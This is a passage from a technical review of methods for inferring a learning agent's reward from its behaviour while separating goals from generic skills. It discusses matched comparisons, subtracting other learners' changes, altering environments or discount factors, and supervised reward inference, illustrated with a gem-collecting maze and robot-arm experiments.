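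They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias to another feature or one that went too far and made the trained model worse, even if the tester knows the true reward. A tester can distinguish these outcomes by training a model on the corrected reward and measuring several features of its behaviour, including ones the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked.

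In the maze, then, a good fit to held-out matched pairs isn't enough to validate the inferred reward. The observer should also train an agent on that reward and record the agent's speed, grabbing and risk-taking, as well as the survival and coverage she matched on. If grabbing has replaced survival as the confound, the trained agent may collect gems of every colour as fast as it can.

Correcting for more features at once reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type together. All four are easy to count, but a learner's ability to plan a route or recover from a mistake is much harder to measure.

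### Choices between equally easy goals

An observer can look for moments when the learner could pursue either of two goals with the same skill, instead of searching a history for runs that happen to match. Suppose a red gem and a blue gem lie equally far from the learner, with the same hazards on the way. Reaching either takes the same ability, so skill can't explain which one the learner chooses. A learner that chose at random would pick red in at least 15 of 20 such choices only about 2% of the time.

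We can interpret such choices without knowing their order in time or estimating how skill affects the gem count. Even a low-skill checkpoint can reveal a preference, as long as it sometimes reaches a gem. The gems should swap places between trials so that a tendency to turn left isn't mistaken for a preference for one gem.

However, the observer has to know which goals to offer. If the learner wants the keys in the maze, a choice of gems will show only that it is indifferent to their colour. A choice between colours also doesn't show how much the learner values a gem compared with staying alive. To test that, the observer could put one red gem in a safe place and three beside a hazard, but skill would then affect the choice again, because a more agile agent runs less risk.

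*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) tested a similar way of cancelling an unwanted influence. Someone choosing between two unfinished trajectories may consider how promising each final state is as well as the reward so far. When both trajectories ended in the same state, the two estimates of promise cancelled out and the method learned the reward faster. The same restriction would help someone observing a learner. If two runs have the same length and the same first and last states, any potential-based reward for reaching useful states adds the same amount to both, so it can't affect which one ranks higher.

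## Comparing learners with different goals or environments

An observer who sees one learner pursue one goal in one environment can learn only a limited amount by matching or adjusting the learner's trajectories. She can learn more by comparing the learner with others, changing the environment so that a skill no longer serves the goal, or studying learners whose rewards she already knows.

### Subtracting another learner's change

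In the maze example, the red-seeker and the blue-seeker improved by the same amount in steps survived and cells visited, and by different amounts in red and blue gems. Subtracting one change from the other gives

(2, 2, 1.4, 0.4) − (2, 2, 0.4, 1.4) = (0, 0, 1, −1)

The common part c cancels, leaving the difference between the two goal-specific parts. Unlike matching within one history, this comparison doesn't require the observer to know in advance which features are generic skills.

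The cosine similarity between the red-seeker's inferred and true rewards rises from 0.44 to 0.71. The difference also contains the blue-seeker's goal with its sign reversed, which keeps the similarity from rising further. Using more comparison learners reduces this effect. If there were ten colours of gem and one learner for each, subtracting the other nine learners' average inferred reward from the red-seeker's would leave a weight of 1 on red and −1/9 on each other colour, for a cosine similarity of 0.95.

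This subtraction, which economists call difference-in-differences, gives the same result as comparing the learners' final behaviour if both started from the same policy. Their histories add information only when they started from different policies, for example because one already collected more red gems before training began.

The method assumes that the learners have the same body, environment and training algorithm, so that only their rewards differ, and that they have made equal progress. It also assumes that the observer knows enough about the other learners' goals to choose a useful comparison. If she unknowingly picked a second red-seeker, the two learners would differ only by noise.

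### Unequal progress and special skills

If the learners progress at different speeds, the difference between their changes again includes generic skill. The table keeps the red-seeker's change fixed and multiplies the blue-seeker's change by a constant.

| Blue-seeker's progress | Red-seeker's change minus blue-seeker's | Squared weight on the two generic features |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | (1, 1, 1.2, −0.3) | 57% |
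| Equal | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0% |
| One and a half times as much | (−1, −1, 0.8, −1.7) | 36% |

In the last row, the observer would conclude that the red-seeker dislikes staying alive, when it has only learned more slowly. She could instead choose checkpoints where both learners survive equally long. That works here because each learner's progress follows a single line, but it may not work if one learner masters survival first and the other exploration.

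Some skills are useful for only one of the goals. Suppose the red gems lie behind closed doors, so the red-seeker learns to open doors and the blue-seeker doesn't. If the number of doors opened rises by 2 for the red-seeker and 0 for the blue-seeker, door-opening gets 67% of the squared weight in the difference. The red-seeker opens doors only to reach the gems, but an agent trained on this reward might open and close them repeatedly. Subtraction removes the skills that the learners share, but the remaining change can still consist largely of means to a goal. Adding a learner that seeks something else behind the doors would make some of the door-opening part of the shared change that subtraction removes.

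### When the shared part is worth keeping

Learners can also share a preference. If the red-seeker and the blue-seeker both learn to avoid trampling flowers because both dislike it, subtraction removes the evidence for that preference along with the generic skills.

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, set out to recover exactly this shared part. They split the reward into two terms:

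reward = task reward + common-sense reward

The task reward is known and differs between tasks, while the common-sense reward is unknown and shared by all tasks. A household robot's task might be to mop the floor or take out the rubbish, but its owner would want it to handle delicate objects carefully and save electricity in either case. People may care more about the shared reward than about any single task.

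The experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Glazer and colleagues invented two simple common-sense rewards, one for moving the hand at a target speed of 0.8 and one for keeping the total size of the arm's actions near 3. They trained experts on the task reward plus one of these, then used an adversarial method based on AIRL to try to recover the common-sense reward from the experts' behaviour.

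With experts on a single task, the imitating agent learned the right speed during reward inference, but an agent trained from scratch on the final learned reward did not, even on the same task with the same target. The correlation between the learned and true common-sense rewards was only 0.18.

Training on five targets within one task helped with new targets in that task, and new agents reached 82–93% of the intended speed. On other tasks, new agents reached only 20–50%. In a later test, an agent with no common-sense reward reached 40%, so the learned reward probably added little outside its own task.

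The final experiment used six tasks with five targets each. The table shows how new agents behaved on a task not used to train the shared reward.

| Reward used to train the agent | Average speed | Average action size | Success rate in the speed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward and learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 2.75 | 98.9% |
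| Task reward only | 0.32 | 1.57 | 100% |
| A single combined reward inferred from experts | 0.11 | 1.30 | 67.5% |

The correlation with the true common-sense reward rose to 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. A baseline that inferred the whole reward without splitting it did worst, although it had seen experts performing the test task.

This method can separate a shared preference from a shared skill because it is given the task rewards. An arm has to move accurately to succeed at any of the tasks, so the task rewards already explain accurate movement. They don't explain why every expert moves at 0.8, so the common-sense term has to account for that. An observer of an unfamiliar learner doesn't know its task reward. She might first learn the shared term from learners with known goals and then hold it fixed while inferring the new learner's goal, but Glazer and colleagues didn't test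 this. They also used trained experts as demonstrators, so the results don't show what happens when skill is still improving.

### Moving the walls

The second design changes the environment so that an agent can reach its goal without the skill it usually needs. If the doors in the maze were left open, an agent seeking red would walk straight through, while an agent that valued opening doors would look for a closed one.

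Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much an experimenter can learn this way. They distinguish two reasons why behaviour leaves a reward uncertain. Representational unidentifiability can't be removed, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to each state changes no decision in any environment. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environments tried so far, and a further experiment may distinguish them.

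In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to location x. It may care only about x, or it may also like location y, which lies on the way. Moving the walls reveals that y is rewarding too. A further change to the maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

An experimenter who could design any environment would need very few to infer an agent's reward. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states by elimination. They pair up the states and let the agent stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair, which halves the number of candidates each time. They then offer the agent a choice between staying in some state for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and the best with probability 1 − p. They adjust p until the agent is indifferent, which gives the value of that state on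 a scale from worst to best. The experimenter can do this for all the states at once, so 100 states would require about 7 environments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 more to place every other state to within 1%.

These choices require almost no skill, since each alternative is one action away. In practice, experimenters have less freedom. In one simulation, they could only add or remove walls in a 10 × 10 maze, where one location was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 at some location. For this setting, Amin and Singh propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible in the worst case. They prove that this method takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

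All this assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. A checkpoint trained in one maze and moved to another may repeat its old habits. If it keeps trying to open doors that are already open, that could mean it values opening doors or that it hasn't adapted yet. The observer should therefore let it continue training on its own reward before drawing a conclusion.

### Patient and impatient drivers

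Changing how much an agent cares about the future can also separate means from ends. Suppose Anna chooses each morning between taking the car and staying at home, which is worth 0. Driving is worth u immediately, and arriving at the harbour is worth h one step later. If she values some randomness, as in the method of Jacq and colleagues, with α = 1, then the log odds of taking the car are

ln(P(car) / P(home)) = u + γh

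With γ = 0.9, Anna takes the car on 71% of days, which gives log odds of 0.9. From this alone, an observer can't tell whether she values driving (u = 0.9, h = 0) or the harbour (u = 0, h = 1). But if a second, less patient driver (γ = 0.5) with the same reward takes the car on 62% of days, the log odds are 0.5, and only u = 0 and h = 1 fit both drivers. If they had valued only driving, the second driver would also have taken the car on 71% of days.

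Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the general result. For a single agent of this kind, every reward that fits its policy has the form

r(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E_{s′}[v(s′)]

where v(s), the value of each state, can be anything. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies 300 of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and the other 100 stay free.

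A second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or environment gives a second formula of this kind. Setting the two formulas equal produces a system of linear equations for the agents' values. If the discount factors or environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues also point out that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, implicitly treats the agent as myopic. It attributes Anna's choice entirely to immediate reward and so assigns driving the full 0.9. This is the same mistake as rewarding a generic skill for its own sake.

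The two situations must also differ enough to outweigh errors in the data. An error of 0.01 in one driver's log odds changes the estimate of h by 0.025 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 1 when they are 0.9 and 0.89, which is enough to make the harbour appear worthless.

Differences in skill can cause errors too. Suppose the second driver is a novice who reaches the harbour only half the time and knows it. Her log odds drop to 0.25. An observer who assumes that both drivers always arrive would infer that the harbour is worth 1.63 and driving −0.56, and so conclude that they dislike driving.

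### Checking whether the environments differ enough

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this requirement into a test that an observer can compute. For each action a, let T¹_a and T²_a be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments. The observer stacks the blocks

(I − γ_1 T¹_a, I − γ_2 T²_a)

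for all the actions into one matrix, where I is the identity matrix. The two experts together have 2|S| unknown values, where |S| is the number of states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, since one value always remains free. In a grid of 100 squares, changing how often the agent slipped in a random direction from 20% to 40% of the time was enough. So was changing only the discount factor.

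Some rewards remain ambiguous no matter how many experts the observer watches. This happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A bonus for sunny days doesn't affect what anyone does, so the observer can't infer it from behaviour.

Such a bonus is also harmless for predicting behaviour. In a windy grid with 400 states, Rolland and colleagues couldn't identify the reward, but any reward that fitted the behaviour of four experts, each facing a different wind pattern, led to the right policy under new patterns. They prove that a reward that fits the observed environments is guaranteed to give the right policy in a new one only if watching an expert there would tell the observer nothing more about the reward. If the observer has only studied mazes where gems lie behind closed doors, she may have no such guarantee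 for a maze where the doors are open.

Knowing which features the reward depends on can reduce how much of this variation is needed. In a model of a company's investment decisions, the matrix had rank 552, below the required 799. But once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the data determined all three weights.

Economists use similar models, called dynamic discrete choice models, often when they can't create a second environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which had taxed new cars heavily for so long that there was little data on the effect of a lower tax. Economists estimated people's preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate the alternatives.

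The review shows that a standard version of these models leads to the same formula for choice probabilities as we used for Anna. The formula is interpreted differently in the economic models, where people's choices look random because the analyst can't see everything that affects them. If these unseen factors change along with the environment, the observer may mistake their effects for a preference. Rawat and Rust still describe identification as a basic problem that both fields share.

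### Training on learners with known rewards

The third design trains a neural network to predict rewards from behaviour, without writing down a model of how rewards lead to behaviour. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train the network on behaviour from many tasks whose rewards they know. One part of the network summarises a set of trajectories, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any given state. The trained network can then infer a new task's reward directly from behaviour in that task.

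Training the network on learners with different known rewards could reduce the confound, because a skill that improves equally in every learner doesn't help to predict a learner's reward. If half the training learners were red-seekers and half blue-seekers, longer survival wouldn't indicate which colour a learner sought. The network would also learn from the known rewards that neither kind of learner valued survival for its own sake.

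The method does work for some very suboptimal behaviour. In one Meta-World test, the arm gestured towards the place where it should put an object but never picked anything up. A score of 1 means the object is at the goal, and 0 means it is no closer than at the start. Agents trained on the inferred rewards averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for agents trained on the true rewards. Three imitation methods scored 0 or less.

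In a harder test, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. The table shows the scores for different amounts of training data.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

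Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a suitable network, the inferred reward approaches the probability-weighted average of the rewards consistent with the behaviour. If a new learner's behaviour fits a reward for red and a reward for blue equally well, the network should give each colour half its value. An agent trained on that reward would collect both, which is the best it can do with that information.

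The proof assumes that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour, and the main experiments satisfy this condition. If the distributions differ, the network could be confidently wrong. For example, if it were trained only on arms that circle the side opposite the goal and then shown an arm that circles the goal itself, it would probably place the goal on the wrong side.

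Differences in skill could have the same effect. Suppose blue gems lie in a safer part of the maze, so the blue-seekers in the training data survive longer. The network could use survival as evidence for blue, and might misclassify a new red-seeker as a blue-seeker if it was unusually good at avoiding hazards. The network could also be given a learner that seeks keys, whose reward matches none of those in the training set.

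The labels can also reintroduce the confound. Schwarzer and colleagues used Meta-World's standard rewards as labels, and these give the arm credit for useful intermediate steps such as grasping the object. A network trained on them learns to reward grasping whether or not anyone values it for its own sake. The rewards for intermediate steps are still useful in practice. When the network predicted them poorly in the picking task, the trained agents often failed to grasp the object at all.

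An observer who can list the possible goals may do better by predicting the goal instead of the whole reward. One version of the method, trained on only 80 tasks, predicted the goal's position and then used a ready-made policy to get there. It scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.76 on picking and placing. This approach leaves no learned reward for an agent to exploit, but it needs a policy that can already carry out every goal on the list.

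The demonstrations in these experiments came from scripted policies. To apply the method to learning histories, an observer would give the network early and late trajectories from each training learner, at several levels of skill.

### Choosing a design

Each design needs information that a single learner's history doesn't contain.

| Design | Data needed | Main assumptions | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
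| Subtract other learners' changes | Histories of similar learners with different goals | Equal progress, and no important preference in common | Differences in skill look like goals, and shared preferences disappear |
| Change the environment | Behaviour under the same reward in two or more environments, or with different discount factors | The agent adapts fully, and the observer knows how each environment works | Old habits or poor skill look like preferences |
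| Train on known rewards | Behaviour and rewards from many tasks, over a thousand in the main robot experiments | The new learner resembles the training learners | Confident errors about unfamiliar learners or goals |

Subtraction takes the least effort for a researcher who trains her own agents, since she can give copies of one agent different rewards and save checkpoints at the same points in training. She could also use these agents for the test with opposed goals. Training on known rewards makes more sense when she expects to study many new learners of the same kind, because she has to collect the data only once.

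An observer can't rerun a person's driving lessons with another destination, but she may be able to offer the person a tram ticket. In that case, changing the environment is the most practical of the three approaches, and unlike modelling the learning rule, it doesn't require her to know how the person learns.

Combining designs can correct some of the errors each makes alone. In the maze with doors, subtraction put most of the weight on opening doors, because only the red-seeker needed to open them. If the observer leaves the doors open and lets both learners retrain from scratch, neither has a reason to learn to open doors. If the other changes stay the same, subtraction again gives (0, 0, 1, −1).
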